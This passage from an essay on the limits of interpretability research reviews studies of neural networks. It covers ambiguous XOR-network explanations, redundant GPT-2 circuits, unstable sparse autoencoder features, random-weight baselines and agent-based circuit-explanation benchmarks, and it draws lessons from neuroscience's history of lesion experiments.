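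The experiment held each transistor on, which differs from removing it, so forcing each one off might have produced a different list. It also recorded only whether a picture appeared, so it couldn't show what any transistor contributed to the calculation.

The other methods had similar trouble. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they did not directly set it. Another method infers influence from how well one signal predicts another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

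This is strong evidence that complete data don't make up for methods applied without much thought, but it doesn't show that experiments can't explain the chip. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors have them. Access made such experiments possible, but the researchers still needed a good idea of which functions to look for.

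### One small network, 45,543 readings

Even a small network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and output, few enough to try every possibility. A program can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first.

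The team used two common interpretability methods. The first finds a circuit and then interprets it. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logical operations that each neuron could be performing, which gave 45,543 consistent readings, or about 536 per circuit on average. The second method starts from a procedure and looks for neurons that match its steps, even when the researchers change the neurons' values. The team tested only two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure.

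A single neuron can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "at least one input is on" if we count activity above ½ as "on", and "both inputs are on" if we count only activity above 1½. Later neurons may rule out one of these interpretations, but often they don't. The ambiguity remains even when we know the neuron's weights and activity exactly, because it comes from describing addition as a logical operation.

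The number of readings grew quickly with the size of the network. When the team widened the two middle layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but adding operations beyond four did not noticeably reduce it further. Large language models have many more tasks to do but are also far larger, and these experiments can't show which difference matters more.

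Méloux and colleagues grant that several explanations may be acceptable if researchers only want to predict and control a network. Williams and colleagues go further, arguing that we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists study the same organism at several levels without contradiction, but the explanations of the XOR network all address the same question at the same level of detail and give conflicting accounts of what the neurons do. The conflict matters if the explanations predict different results for an experiment nobody has run, such as removing a particular neuron, which is easy to do in a network.

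Matching a network to a procedure can become meaningless if the rules for matching are too loose. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any procedure if researchers may translate its activity into the procedure's steps in any way they like. The paper also reports perfect matches for language models with random weights on a task they can't do, completing a sentence with the right name. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, but their results then depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly, which seems to be false for some concepts.

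Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found several sets of connections in GPT-2 that can each do the same name task. A search program looked for a small set that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. It found one set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289, with only 96 in common. With either set alone, the model chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues argue that this is not compensation, because both sets exist in the undamaged model.

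The experiment shows convincingly that a circuit's ability to do a task alone doesn't identify how the model does it. It is weaker evidence that the model has many mechanisms at once, because each test switched off about 96 per cent of the model's connections, which is itself severe damage. When the team switched off only the first set of connections, the model chose the right name 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between two names, even though 93 per cent of the second set was still in place. The second set may therefore work only when most of the network is switched off. Choosing some 1,200 connections out of about 32,500 to make a task succeed is also a kind of training, and it could produce a solution that the whole model doesn't use.

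### Features that come and go

Researchers often look for features by training a second, simpler network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a long list of patterns and rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few of them. If the patterns are the first network's features, training the autoencoder again should produce the same list.

Full access to a network often doesn't remove the old causes of error. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares dictionaries of 131,000 patterns trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting values. Only 30 per cent of the patterns were shared.

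In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 smaller dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a pattern as recurring if another dictionary contained one within about 45 degrees of it, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. On average, patterns recurred about 75 per cent of the time, but most recurred either almost always or almost never. The stable patterns carried most of the information, and removing them did much more harm than removing four times as many unstable ones.

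As a group, the unstable patterns occupied much the same region in every dictionary, so they were not just noise. Dictionaries can describe the same region with different patterns, just as two surveyors can draw different axes on the same map. This is a good reason to trust the stable patterns and the shared regions more than any single unstable pattern.

But a pattern can recur without being a feature the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four dictionary designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9 per cent, while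 another found 3 of the 3,200. The share of variation accounted for, which is the usual measure of success, therefore can't show whether a dictionary has found the right features.

The team also trained dictionaries on real language models while keeping some of the dictionaries' parts at or near random values. These scored almost as well as ordinary dictionaries on how easily someone could describe their patterns in words (0.87 against 0.90), and slightly better on making targeted changes to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

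Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. Dictionaries trained on models with random weights often produced patterns about as easy to describe as those from trained models. One possible explanation is that text already has a structure of rare, distinct words, and a random network preserves much of it. Patterns in later layers did respond to a wider variety of words in trained models than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one word or a few, but the standard scores did not capture this difference.

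Neuroscientists can't compare a brain with an otherwise identical one that has never developed or learned. Researchers can easily compare a trained network with an otherwise identical untrained one, and this comparison exposed a weakness in a popular method, but only once someone thought to make it.

### Networks whose workings are known

The best evidence for optimism comes from small networks that researchers have worked out in detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) as evidence that networks can learn genuine algorithms. Nanda's team studied a small transformer that adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, and starts again from zero at 113, as a clock starts again at 12. The network represents each number as an angle, so that adding numbers amounts to adding angles, and scores each possible answer *c* by

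cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The score for a candidate answer *c* is largest when *c* is correct. The network uses several values of *w*, because a wrong answer that scores well with one will usually score badly with another. The team found this procedure in the network's weights and activity and checked it by removing parts of the calculation. In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that similar networks sometimes learn a different procedure for the same sums. They discovered this by training many networks on one task, whereas biologists cannot raise the same animal more than once.

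Researchers can also train a network to contain a known circuit. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) converted short programs for simple tasks, such as counting or sorting, into networks. For each one, they then trained a more natural-looking network to keep the same internal steps. Researchers can test a circuit-finding method by comparing its results with the known circuits.

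In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 of these networks with the circuits already marked. The agents had to identify the role of each of 163 components and the task each circuit performed. At best, they assigned 79 per cent of the components to the correct one of five types of role and identified 83 per cent of the tasks. Always naming the most common type would have been right for 44 per cent of the components. The agents failed mostly in testing their ideas, because of incomplete plans or faulty code, and less often in forming them. In an ordinarily trained model, Llama-3-8B, the better of two agents correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit for adding three numbers. Newer models might do better.

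These benchmarks test whether a method can find a mechanism that someone put into the network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that researchers have no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Chen and colleagues add that the benchmarks assume a single right answer, which ordinary training may not produce.

Researchers can also control the task a network learns without dictating how the network solves it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers on short logical proofs, some using one rule and others combining several. Some components were in the circuit for combined proofs but not in those for single rules. In one model, removing these components reduced accuracy on combined proofs and left single-rule proofs mostly intact. Jonas and Kording did not have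 this kind of control over what their chip computed.

The same study shows how a comparison between networks can mislead. Two versions of a model seemed to rely on most of the same attention heads, but many heads had tied scores. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared connections instead of heads, the overlap was low from the start.

### Which causes remain

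Full access to a network removes errors that come from measuring the wrong object or accidentally damaging the right one. Goltz and Ferrier argued for years about how much cortex Goltz had left in his dogs. That dispute could not arise over a network, because a researcher can list exactly which units are missing. Only people with the weights have this access, and companies keep the weights of many leading models private.

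Full access reduces errors that come from relying on a single experiment. A researcher can silence a part in several ways, test it on new tasks, and repeat the work on another network trained from scratch. Retraining many times is practical for small networks but not for the largest models. Researchers can also have complete access and still try only one kind of damage, as Jonas and Kording did in their lesion experiments.

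Full access to a network does little to correct a wrong list of functions, a misleading test or a badly described phenomenon. A researcher can read every weight in the XOR network and still assume that a neuron that adds its inputs must be a logical gate. Williams and colleagues recommend also studying behaviour, including unusual cases and the ways a model breaks down, to learn what needs explaining before looking inside the model for the cause.

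Full access to a network also makes it easier to force a fit between a theory and the data. Gall's 27 faculties gave him enough freedom to explain away most misfits, and researchers who can search millions of circuits or translations of a network's activity by computer have much more. They can guard against this by running the same search on a network that can't do the task. If the search finds a match there too, as it did for Sutter and colleagues, then a match in the trained network is no evidence of how that network works.
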